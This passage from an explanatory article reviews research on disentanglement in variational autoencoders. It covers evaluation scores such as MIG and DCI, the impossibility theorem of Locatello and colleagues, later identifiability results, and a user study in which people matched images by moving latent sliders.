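If the discriminator cannot tell the two sets apart, *D* is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. If *D* is 0.8 for every unshuffled code, the estimate is 1.39 nats. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but that the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a higher γ.

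β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the images in the current batch. A randomly chosen batch would usually lack the image that a given code came from, and would make the code look far too improbable, so the estimator always includes that image and adjusts the weights. The result is still biased.

On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's test at its best setting, compared with 0.73 for the β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Both methods could find position and size but had trouble with rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih partly attributed this to the normally distributed latent dimensions, which suit continuous properties better than a choice among three shapes. On a dataset of coloured three-dimensional objects, the best models of both kinds scored a perfect 1.00, but many other runs failed to separate shape from size.

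A low total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If all the dimensions but one collapse to the prior, total correlation is zero, and the remaining dimension can mix as many factors as its capacity allows. Kim and Mnih therefore compare models only at similar reconstruction errors.

### Mutual information gap and DCI

Chen and colleagues also proposed a score, the mutual information gap (MIG). It uses the entropy of a factor, which is the number of bits needed to specify its value, and the mutual information between the factor and a latent dimension, which is the number of those bits that the dimension provides. For each factor, the gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest mutual information across the latent dimensions, divided by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average gap over all factors and lies between 0 and 1.

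Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. It shares 1.5 bits with one latent dimension and 0.5 bits with the next most informative one, so the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If the second dimension also shared 1.5 bits, the gap would be zero, however well the two dimensions together determined the factor. If a β-VAE encodes rotation as the cosine and sine of the angle, the two dimensions carry about the same information about the angle, so rotation would add almost nothing to the score even if neither dimension responded to anything else.

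Chen and colleagues used the MIG to compare methods on synthetic faces and on dSprites, where they left shape out of the evaluation. β-TCVAE had the highest median score. Its runs with lower total correlation tended to have a higher MIG, a relation that was weaker for β-VAEs. But runs in the lower-scoring half could still do poorly, even though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The factors in these datasets vary independently, which favours a penalty on dependence between latent dimensions. In a further test, the researchers varied only the two pose angles of the faces and made some combinations up to four times as likely as others. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, though less often.

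The DCI score (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, though many papers report only the disentanglement part. To compute that part, a researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the latent dimensions, and records how important each dimension was for each prediction. The disentanglement score is 1 if every dimension is important for at most one factor, and falls as dimensions become important for several. Encoding rotation in two dimensions, as the cosine and sine of the angle, does not lower the score, because each dimension still predicts only rotation.

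Both scores require the true factor values. Computing the mutual information between a dimension and size requires knowing the size in each image, and DCI's predictors have to be trained on those values. Kim and Mnih point out that training without labels is most useful when the factors are unknown, which is also when the scores can't be computed. Neither score measures whether a person can understand a dimension.

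### When the scores mislead

Joshi and colleagues tested the disentanglement scores rather than the models. They wrote encoders as formulas instead of training them, so they knew in advance which factors each latent dimension contained and could attribute any misleading result to the score.

They concentrated on DCI and two other scores, one of which was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC pairs each factor with a latent dimension so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages them. An encoder that mixed all the factors scored as high as 0.97 when the factors were strongly correlated with one another. An encoder that kept only one factor out of ten got a perfect score, because the MCC counts only the pairs it can form. Random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many latent dimensions as test examples, because some dimensions matched the factors by chance.

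The disentanglement part of DCI failed in other ways. It fell below 1 for a perfect encoder when one factor was a function of another, since the predictor could then use either dimension for both factors. When there were more latent dimensions than factors, its score for an encoder that mixed the factors rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to 0.80 with ten. It correctly stayed near 1 when factors were encoded as a sine and a cosine, while the MCC fell to about 0.85.

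These tests don't cover discrete factors or encoders with random outputs, and they can't show how often the same problems occur in trained VAEs. They are still a reason to distrust a single score, especially on correlated data. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size for comparison.

A further difficulty is that the list of factors may not be unique. In one of their examples, an electrical circuit has four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that records just temperature and current loses no information, but a score based on all four factors may penalise it. None of the scores they tested could detect that a factor was redundant when it depended jointly on two others.

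### Evaluation without known factors

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, offer a score that needs no factor values. They also combine earlier objectives in a model called bfVAE, whose loss is

reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ × total correlation

The target *C* starts at zero and rises during training, so the network can gradually encode more information. If *C* stays at 0, the model is a β-VAE when γ = 0 and a FactorVAE when β = 1.

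To evaluate a model, Lang and colleagues traverse each latent dimension from many starting images and measure how much every pixel varies. This produces a map for each dimension of the pixels it affects. Because retraining can reorder the dimensions, they match the maps from different runs before averaging them. Their latent space separation index (LSSI) measures how little the maps overlap. For two dimensions with maps *a* and *b*, the central quantity is Σ|a_i − b_i| / Σ(a_i + b_i), which is 1 if the dimensions affect separate pixels and 0 if the maps are identical. The full index also falls if the dimensions leave much of the image unaffected, or if one dimension accounts for most of the changes.

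On CelebA, bfVAE scored 0.116, FactorVAE 0.052 and an ordinary VAE 0.029. The reconstruction error was 11.07 for bfVAE and 10.16 for the ordinary VAE. The β-VAE in this comparison had only one informative dimension and scored zero, so this result is little evidence of how a β-VAE with a better setting would score. Some of bfVAE's dimensions mainly affected hair, skin tone and lighting, head direction, or the background.

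The index suits parts better than properties. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites affect largely the same pixels when averaged over many images, so a model with a perfect dimension for each would still get a low score. Lang and colleagues describe the LSSI as a proxy. They checked it against scores that use known factors, but only on two synthetic datasets of tables, not images. The agreement was less consistent than they report. On one dataset, the β-VAE came last of six models on the traversal-based LSSI but third on Kim and Mnih's test.

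### A chosen structure instead of independence

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that independence is the wrong target for complex data. The factors behind real images may be dependent, and there may be far more factors than latent dimensions, which would make one dimension per factor impossible. Many datasets may have no well-defined set of true factors.

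They propose a broader aim, which they call decomposition. It has two requirements:

- **The codes of different images overlap by a suitable amount.** With too little overlap, the latent space becomes a lookup table in which neighbouring codes need not represent similar images. With too much, a code says little about its image.
- **The codes of the whole dataset follow a structure that someone has chosen.** The prior expresses that structure, which might be independence, a set of clusters, or sparsity, where each image uses only a few of the dimensions.

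In their analysis, β directly controls only the overlap. With normal distributions, the β-VAE objective equals, up to a rescaling of the latent space, the ordinary ELBO plus (β − 1) ln σ for each dimension, which rewards noisier codes. With the standard normal prior, rotating the codes also leaves the objective unchanged if the decoder reverses the rotation. The objective therefore does not favor the true factors over mixtures of them. Locatello and colleagues proved a more general impossibility theorem about this problem in the same year.

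The usual encoder is an important exception, because it outputs a separate σ for each dimension and so can't produce the correlated noise that most rotations would require. Mathieu and colleagues accept that this restriction favours some directions over others, and that a higher β can strengthen the effect. This may help explain why Higgins and colleagues so often found dimensions that matched familiar properties.

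In their own experiments on dSprites, raising β with the standard prior did not improve scores on Kim and Mnih's test, whereas Higgins and colleagues had reported a large gain on their own, easier test. Scores varied widely among 100 networks trained with the same settings. Giving the prior a different variance in each dimension, which removes its rotational symmetry, improved the average score at the same reconstruction error.

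To impose other structures, Mathieu and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between q(z) and the prior. They tried a sparse prior on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Under this prior, each dimension has an 80% chance of coming from a narrow distribution around zero, which effectively switches it off. The model then encoded trousers, dresses and shirts in largely different sets of dimensions. One dimension changed the gap between trouser legs, another the width of a dress at the top, and a third the sleeves of T-shirts, dresses and coats.

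The dimension for the gap between the legs does not apply to shirts, so a code that can switch it off suits the data better than one in which every dimension applies to every picture. However, the researchers picked these examples from strongly active dimensions and did not measure how many of the others had a clear meaning. Their approach also requires the user to choose the structure. They reply that independence is a choice too, though people who aim for disentanglement rarely present it as one. The added penalty remains a practical obstacle because they found no generally reliable way to estimate how far q(z) is from a chosen prior.

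## Whether training without labels can find the true factors

Mathieu and colleagues' argument about rotated codes applies to the β-VAE. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves that a similar problem affects every method that learns from images alone. The theorem, first published in 2019, concerns identifiability. Latent factors are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering.

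### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises.

- Each image arises in two steps: a process draws a value for every factor, then produces an image from those values.
- There are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent.
- The learning method sees the images and nothing else.
- Nothing is known about how the process turns factors into images.

Under these assumptions, infinitely many other sets of factors fit the images exactly as well as the true set, and each factor in these sets depends on all the true factors. Mathematically, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and every output of *f* depends on every input almost everywhere.

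Two normally distributed factors show why. Let *s* be an object's size and *p* its position, both scaled to follow the standard normal distribution, and suppose they are independent. Define

a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2

The new variables a and b both have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so (a, b) has the same distribution as (s, p).

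Two programs can make the same images from different factors. One draws *s* and *p* at random and renders the object. The other draws *a* and *b* at random, computes s = (a + b)/√2 and p = (a − b)/√2, and renders the object in the same way. Every image has the same probability under both programs, so no number of images is enough to tell which program made them. But in the second program, raising *a* by 1 while holding *b* fixed raises size and position by 0.71 each. An encoder that outputs *s* and *p* is therefore perfectly disentangled if the first program made the images and completely entangled if the second one did.

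The same construction works for other distributions. If size and position are uniform between 0 and 1, we can replace each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, take the sum and difference as before, and convert the results back to percentiles. For example, a size of 0.84 and a position of 0.50 correspond to normal values of about 1 and 0. Both become 0.71, which converts back to 0.76. The new values are also uniform and independent, and rotating by other angles gives other such pairs.

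Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues add an explicit construction in which the two sets of factors are completely entangled with each other. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar one to hold for dependent factors.

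The theorem rules out a method that works for every process that might have made the images, but a method could still work on a particular kind of image. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a successful method needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and data for which the preferred solution is the true one.

### More than 14,000 trained models

Existing methods might already have inductive biases that suit the images researchers use. To test this, Locatello and colleagues compared six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the permitted KL divergence, and both versions of DIP-VAE directly penalise correlations between latent dimensions.

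They trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on eight datasets, 14,400 models in total. The seed determines the starting weights and other random elements of training. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. The datasets included dSprites, three versions of it with added colour or busy backgrounds, and photographs of a robotic arm.

No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores within a dataset. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often beat one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. The study used penalty strengths chosen in advance, so some methods might have done better at other values.

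A person without labels would still have to choose one of these models. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the estimated total correlation, could guide that choice, but none reliably predicted the disentanglement scores.

They also chose the method and penalty strength using a dataset with known factors, then tested whether those settings worked in other cases. With the same dataset and score but a new random seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 81.9% of trials. This fell to 59.6% on a different dataset, and to 52.7%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the score changed. Even with good settings, there remains the problem of telling which random seeds gave good results.

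The penalties mostly act on codes sampled with noise, while people usually interpret the means. In most models the sampled dimensions were nearly uncorrelated, but for β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty increased the dependence between the means. Noise can hide this dependence. If two means each have a variance of 0.01 and always move together, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each, the correlation between the sampled values is only 0.01.

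Different scores could also rank the same two models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues found a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE whose latent traversals looked about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE had the higher mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), but the DIP-VAE had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

Some of the 14,400 models separated the factors well, but nobody could have identified those models without the factor values, which unsupervised training is supposed to make unnecessary.

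### How the encoder's noise favours some directions

If nothing in a VAE favoured the true factors, good runs should be much rarer than they are. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* attributes this preference to the restriction that Mathieu and colleagues also noted. The encoder's covariance matrix, which describes the noise in the code, is diagonal, so the noise in different dimensions is uncorrelated. Researchers probably chose this form because it is easy to compute, hence the "accident" in the title.

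To see the effect, suppose that a one-unit step in position moves the list of pixel values by a distance of 5, and a one-unit step in size moves it by 1, in perpendicular directions. If the encoder gives each property its own dimension, with noise σ_p and σ_s, the noise adds an average squared error of

25σ_p² + σ_s²

When the noise is small, the KL term depends almost entirely on the product σ_p σ_s. Suppose this product can be no smaller than 0.01. The error is then lowest, at 0.10, when its two terms are equal, which happens at σ_p ≈ 0.045 and σ_s ≈ 0.22. The code represents position more precisely because position affects more of the picture.

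If the encoder uses the sum and difference instead, a unit step in either dimension moves the pixels by √13, since (25 + 1)/2 = 13, and the error is 13(σ_a² + σ_b²). Its lowest value, at σ = 0.1 for both, is 0.26. The mixed code produces 2.6 times as much error from noise for the same KL term. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could avoid this extra error by correlating the noise in *a* and *b*, so training would not favor either code.

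More generally, the lowest error depends on the product of the distances that the pixels move for a unit step in each dimension. Rotating the code changes this product, which is smallest when the movements are perpendicular. The principal components of a dataset are also perpendicular, and a VAE finds something similar around each image. The proof assumes that each dimension is clearly active or passive, and optimises the noise and the rotation separately from the rest of training.

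Experiments support the explanation. On dSprites, the β-VAE scored 0.33 on a variant of the mutual information gap. The same model with a full covariance matrix scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain auto-encoder. The β-VAE's decoder also came closest to having perpendicular effects, while the full-covariance decoder was nearly as far from this as a random decoder.

These preferred directions can fail to match the properties people name for at least three reasons.

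- **Two properties may have equally strong effects.** Moving a round blob to the right changes the pixels as much as moving it down. If the distances in the example were 5 and 5 instead of 5 and 1, the error would be 0.50 for both codes. The two diagonals would then be as good as horizontal and vertical position.
- **People may divide the variation differently.** Widening a tall rectangle moves its long edges, and lengthening it moves its short ones, so these effects are perpendicular and differ in strength. The encoder's noise favours width and height, while a person might think in terms of size and elongation.
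- **Named properties may have similar effects.** In a portrait, brighter lighting and paler skin both raise the values of many of the same pixels. A code with perpendicular effects can't give each of them its own dimension.

### Factors with perpendicular effects

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) turn the preference for perpendicular effects into an assumption that restricts how the true factors can produce images. Under this assumption, which they call functional orthogonality, a small change in one factor at any point moves the image in a direction perpendicular to the effect of every other factor. The impossibility theorem does not include this restriction.

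In the example with distances of 5 and 1, the assumption rules out the sum and difference because the effects of *a* and *b* have an inner product of (25 − 1)/2 = 12, while perpendicular effects have an inner product of zero. If both distances were 5, the inner product would be zero and the mixture would satisfy the assumption.

Perpendicular effects are therefore not enough to identify the true factors. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. The factors in each description have perpendicular effects, yet each description mixes the other's factors.

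They prove that the true factors are identifiable, up to order and a rescaling of each dimension, if one of two further conditions holds. Either the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, or the factors are bounded and every combination of their values is possible. The second condition allows correlated factors. Altitude and temperature, for instance, usually vary together, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. A ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates meet this condition on a rectangular field but not on a round one, where the ball cannot be at the far right and the far top at once.

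The proof also requires a smooth, invertible process and a technical limit on how the factors interact. It does not cover two independent normal factors, the simplest case of the impossibility theorem.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that convert data into a simple distribution and can compute the exact probability of each example. They generated artificial data from three, six or nine factors, some independent and some dependent, using processes that satisfied the theory's assumptions. They trained 720 models, some with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects and some without. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but only the penalised ones recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. Dependence between the factors made little difference. These results confirm the theory for data designed to meet its assumptions,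 but they don't show how often real photographs meet them.

Normalizing flows also provide an argument about why VAEs disentangle. Because a flow is invertible, fitting the data as well as possible amounts to minimising the KL divergence between q(z), the distribution of the codes, and the prior. With a standard normal prior, this divergence is the sum of the total correlation and each dimension's KL divergence from the prior, which are the last two parts of a VAE's KL term.

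Training thus pushes a flow towards independent dimensions just as it does a VAE, yet ordinary flows generally don't disentangle the factors. Simon and colleagues conclude that a penalty on total correlation cannot by itself explain why VAEs succeed, and that the encoder's diagonal covariance explains the rest.

They checked this by replacing the β-VAE's usual encoder distribution with a more flexible one produced by a flow, while keeping the architecture and training procedure the same. Averaged over ten seeds, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a dataset of rendered objects. On Kim and Mnih's test, the dSprites score fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, less than the spread between seeds.

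Independence still seems to help once the effects are close to perpendicular. In the same comparison on dSprites, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation more heavily, reached DCI scores of 0.25 and 0.30.

Simon and colleagues count something as a separate factor only if its effects are perpendicular to those of the other factors. By that definition, lighting and skin tone in a portrait would not count as two factors, though most people would name them separately. The new result therefore disagrees with the impossibility theorem less than it seems to, because the theorem allows any factors and any process, while the new result applies only to factors that meet this definition.

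### Factors that act on different pixels

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also defines factors by how they change the image, and places almost no conditions on how often their values occur together. Under the strictest of its several definitions, two factors are independent if they change separate sets of pixels, as the positions of two balls on opposite sides of a picture would. Changing a latent dimension that mixed the two positions would alter the pixels of both balls, so a decoder that has to keep its factors' pixels separate could not use such a dimension.

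A factor here may consist of several numbers, such as the horizontal position, vertical position and size of one ball. Matthes and colleagues require that a factor can't be split into smaller factors that act on separate pixels. They prove that if a decoder reproduces the images and keeps its own factors separate, it recovers the true factors, though possibly in a different order and with the numbers within each factor recoded in any invertible way. This recoding matters for interpretation because a vector that describes one ball may still mix the ball's size with its position.

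A looser definition allows two factors to affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. This covers shadows, reflections and objects that partly hide one another. The proof then needs extra conditions, including that the learned decoder has no more links between latent dimensions and pixels than the true process has.

Even the looser definition doesn't separate a single square's size from its horizontal position. Moving the square right changes pixels along its left and right edges, while enlarging it about its centre changes pixels along all four. Every pixel that depends on position therefore also depends on size. These two definitions suit objects and parts better than the properties of one object, though Matthes and colleagues also propose criteria based on sparsity and on higher-order interactions between factors.

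Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, looks for factors at one data point at a time instead of one set that applies to every image. His method uses an estimate of how probability varies around the point and a measure of distance, which can come from an already trained encoder. From these it finds directions that are independent at that point, to a second-order approximation. In tests on several curved spaces, it recovered the known sources regardless of the choice of coordinates. The method does not assume that an encoder is invertible everywhere, but a direction found at one image may not have the same meaning at another.

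### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Two training runs can produce the same representation without either matching the true factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if every successful run gives the same result up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that result also matches the factors behind the data. Both definitions allow a small error.

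Their main theorem concerns models whose final outputs are the same in every run. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the codes from two runs differ by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). When L = 0, the error is zero. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound only by a factor of about three.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove the unknown rotation. Whitening first transforms the codes so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the dimensions least normally distributed, because mixtures of independent signals tend to be closer to normal than the signals themselves.

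Suppose size and position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When their sum is at its maximum, their difference must be zero, so the sum and difference are dependent and ICA can reject them. If the two factors are instead normal with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, and ICA can't reject them on these grounds. The percentile construction described earlier mixes uniform factors into new ones that are also uniform and independent, but it stretches some distances far more than others. The limit on distortion is meant to exclude such mixtures.

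Nelson and colleagues need more assumptions for the result to match the true factors. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the process that makes the images must distort distances only within limits, and the auto-encoder must reconstruct the images perfectly. A white square that moves sideways is a simple case of limited distortion, since each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on distortion are hard to check in practice.

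They tested agreement between runs on several pairs of independently trained networks. For masked auto-encoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, ICA reduced the mismatch nearly 60% as much as the best possible rotation did. For a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figure was 40%. Separate runs therefore had much in common, but ICA alone did not fully align them.

To test whether the learned factors matched the true ones, they applied ICA to the codes of a plain auto-encoder. They used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to limit how much the decoder distorts distances. The main measure was modularity, which is high when each latent dimension encodes only one factor.

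| Model | Average modularity over four datasets | Modularity on photographs of a robotic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain auto-encoder | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Plain auto-encoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The average supports the claim that disentanglement does not require a VAE, but the advantage came from three datasets of rendered scenes and disappeared on the real photographs. Nelson and colleagues took the β-VAE and β-TCVAE scores from an earlier paper and, like that paper, used known factor values to select their own models. The results therefore show the method at its best. They do not solve the problem of selecting good models without those values, which Locatello and colleagues identified.

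### What a little extra information adds

All these replies restrict either the process that makes the images or the description of that process. The theorem also assumes that the method receives only images, so another way around it is to provide additional information.

A few labels can show that a code mixes the factors. In the earlier example with normally distributed size and position, someone might measure a size of 1 in two images whose positions are 0 and 1. A dimension that tracks size would have the same value for both images. In the mixed code, *a* rises from 0.71 to 1.41 and *b* falls from 0.71 to 0, so neither tracks size. With noisy networks and more factors, a reliable test needs more labels. People can also use labels to choose among trained models, which addresses the problem of random seeds, or add them to the training objective.

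**Paired images.** In two successive frames of a video, an object may move without changing size. A code with separate dimensions for size and position then changes in one dimension, while a code that mixes them changes in both. Training can therefore favor the separate code by requiring each pair to share as many latent values as possible. No one has to measure any factor, but if size and position always change together, the pairs give no basis for separating them. Locatello and colleagues consider such relations between images a realistic source of information, especially in video.

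The identifiable VAE (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) uses an auxiliary variable, an extra observation about each image such as when or where it was taken. Its prior depends on this variable and assumes that the factors are independent once the variable is known.

For example, suppose the images come from two places and the factors are normally distributed in each. In the first place, size has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1. In the second, the variances are reversed. The correlation between *a* and *b* is then 0.6 in the first place and −0.6 in the second. If the two sets are the same size, these correlations cancel in the pooled images, but a model that is given the place of each image can reject the mixture.

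One place would not be enough, because halving the scale of size would give both factors a variance of 1, and their sum and difference would again be independent. No single rescaling does this in both places. Allowing a nonlinear decoder leaves more alternatives to exclude, so the general theorem requires the factor distributions to vary in more ways than in this example.

Simon and colleagues object that such information is not always available and that using it gives up some of the appeal of unsupervised learning. But using it replaces an assumption about every possible image with information a person can collect. Labels also specify which property the dimension should follow, whereas pairs and auxiliary variables can separate two factors without indicating what either of them is.

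### Identified factors still need names

Even a perfect identifiability result doesn't determine the order or sign of the latent dimensions, and often doesn't determine their scale. The definition of disentanglement doesn't fix these either. A person can work them out with a latent traversal if the factor is something they can recognise.

Identifiability doesn't guarantee that the recovered factors will be the ones people want or can easily describe. If the true process generates rectangles from their width and height, a successful method recovers width and height, even if the user wants to control size and elongation. A true factor may also have no name, such as one that changes a chair's seat and legs together, and recovering it exactly would not make it easier to describe. User studies are needed to test how well people can work with a model's dimensions.

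A dimension can also be useful before anyone has named it. Nelson and colleagues applied whitening and ICA to the codes from a large masked auto-encoder trained on microscope images of cells. They then trained a classifier to detect whether an experimenter had disturbed a particular gene, and tested it on plates of cells not used in training. For the gene EIF3H, the score rose from 0.682 with the original codes to 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random rotation of the whitened codes gave 0.725, so the further gain from ICA depended on the particular rotation it found.

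ICA also concentrated the relevant information in fewer dimensions. After ICA, the most useful quarter of the dimensions predicted the disturbances 39% better than the rest did, compared with 16% for the original codes. This could help a biologist decide which dimensions to examine first, but the biologist would still have to work out what each one measures in the cells.

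## What people can do with the latent dimensions of a variational auto-encoder

Scores such as DCI and the mutual information gap compare latent dimensions with recorded factors, without requiring anyone to look at the dimensions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues instead asked people to use the dimensions. Each participant saw two images and a slider for each latent dimension, and had to move the sliders until the first image matched the second. The team knew of no earlier work comparing disentanglement scores with how well people understand a model.

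### Matching a target with sliders

The model produces both images by decoding the codes of two images that were not used for training, so some setting of the sliders always reproduces the target exactly. The task therefore measures how well people can control the decoder, not how faithfully the model reconstructs real images.

The picture changed immediately as a participant moved a slider, and a percentage showed how closely the picture agreed with the target. A question counted as solved at 90% agreement, or 75% for MNIST. Participants could skip a question after 30 seconds of active work, or 45 seconds for MNIST.

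The study used dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines, a dataset the researchers made themselves. Each Sinelines example is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its five factors are the slope and intercept of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave.

For dSprites and Sinelines, the team compared a plain auto-encoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders were the true factors. For the third model, they trained a decoder on the recorded factor values of dSprites and used the formula for Sinelines. All three models had five dimensions.

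Most participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Ninety people took part in the study of dSprites and Sinelines, 15 for each combination of dataset and task (the second task, described below, had two versions). Each person worked with all three models in random order, and the slider task had five questions per model. Another 105 people worked with MNIST, 15 for each of seven models, and each person answered seven questions about one model.

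The researchers also asked students to think aloud as they worked. Three took part in a pilot on dSprites and Sinelines, and ten in a study on MNIST.

### How often people reached the target

The completion rate is the share of questions that participants solved. They also rated the difficulty of each model from 1 to 7.

| Dataset | Model with five latent dimensions | DCI disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty |
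|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain auto-encoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain auto-encoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Plain auto-encoder | – | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | – | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 0.51 | 5.7 |
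| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 0.73 | 3.4 |

On dSprites, the average participant solved fewer than a fifth of the questions with the auto-encoder, about half with the VAE, and three quarters with the true factors. Even perfect disentanglement did not lead to perfect performance. If 75% is treated as the practical ceiling, the VAE closed 60% of the gap between the auto-encoder and that ceiling.

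The researchers ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.00011 before calling a difference significant. The difference between the auto-encoder and the true factors was significant on both datasets. The difference between the auto-encoder and the VAE on dSprites had a p-value of 0.0009, which would be convincing in a single test but was not significant under this threshold.

On MNIST, the VAE's advantage over the auto-encoder shrank to 0.02 in completion rate, or about one seventh of a question per person. With 15 people per model and the reported spread between them, the standard error of this difference is about 0.10, so the result is compatible with a true gain of 0.2 or a loss of nearly 0.2. Participants also rated the VAE as slightly harder. These results don't support the common belief that the ordinary KL term is enough to make the dimensions readable, though they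 don't rule out that a VAE is easier to understand than a plain auto-encoder.

One possible reason for the difference between datasets is that MNIST images vary in which digit they show. A VAE with five continuous dimensions has to encode the digit as well as its slant and thickness, and a slider that turns a 3 into a 5 and then a 6 may also change the stroke. In dSprites, most of the variation is in properties that change by degree.

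The β-TCVAE, which penalizes total correlation more heavily, did better than the VAE by 0.22, about twice the standard error. This suggests that a method developed on synthetic images also helps people with real handwriting. InfoGAN came between the two. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. InfoGAN's generator is also trained so that part of its input code can be recovered from the image.

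The best MNIST result, a score of 0.73, depended on giving the model the digit in each image during training. Its users had a row of buttons for choosing the digit in addition to five sliders, so they could set the digit first and then adjust only the style. The score shows how useful one well-chosen, labelled control can be, but it is little evidence of what unsupervised training can achieve.

Doubling the number of continuous dimensions to ten lowered the average rate only from 0.38 to 0.35 for the auto-encoder and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the labelled model. But the median number of questions solved, out of seven, fell from three to one for users of the auto-encoder and rose from five to six for users of the labelled model.

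### The names people chose

The ten students in the MNIST sessions could type a name next to each slider. Half used models with five continuous dimensions, and half used models with ten.

At most one person named each slider of the five-dimensional auto-encoder. One of the names was "791", presumably because the slider moved between those digits. The labelled model did much better. Four people named its digit buttons, calling them "number", "digit" (twice) and "class", and five described one of its sliders as some form of rotation or skew. Other sliders were less clear. People named one of them "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus".

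People often named the β-TCVAE's sliders after digits, such as "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob" for one slider and "6-7" and "7-6?" for another. The names for each slider agree well, but they describe a slider that changes the digit along with the shape of the stroke, so agreement between people doesn't show that a dimension is disentangled. The researchers also decided for themselves which names counted as consistent, and with at most five people per model, agreement is hard to measure precisely.

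Participants were good at noticing dimensions that did almost nothing. Training had left three of the β-TCVAE's ten dimensions nearly unused, so their sliders had little effect, and participants marked them "ignore", "nothing", "no" or "x".

One participant could tell physically what some of the β-TCVAE's sliders did but had no agreed word for it. This is expected for a generative factor that everyday language doesn't describe, and it suggests that naming a slider's effect may not always be easier than predicting it.

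None of the ten people said they understood a model completely. When asked whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant, users of the five-dimensional labelled model gave an average rating of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the auto-encoder. With ten dimensions, the labelled model's rating fell to 2.4, even though the online participants completed about as many questions as with five.

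### Two sliders that move a shape diagonally

In the pilot, one student worked with the VAE trained on dSprites. The student soon found that the third slider changed the shape's size and that the first two moved it diagonally. The diagonal movement confused the student, partly because it didn't follow a straight line, and the student resorted to trying the two sliders at random.

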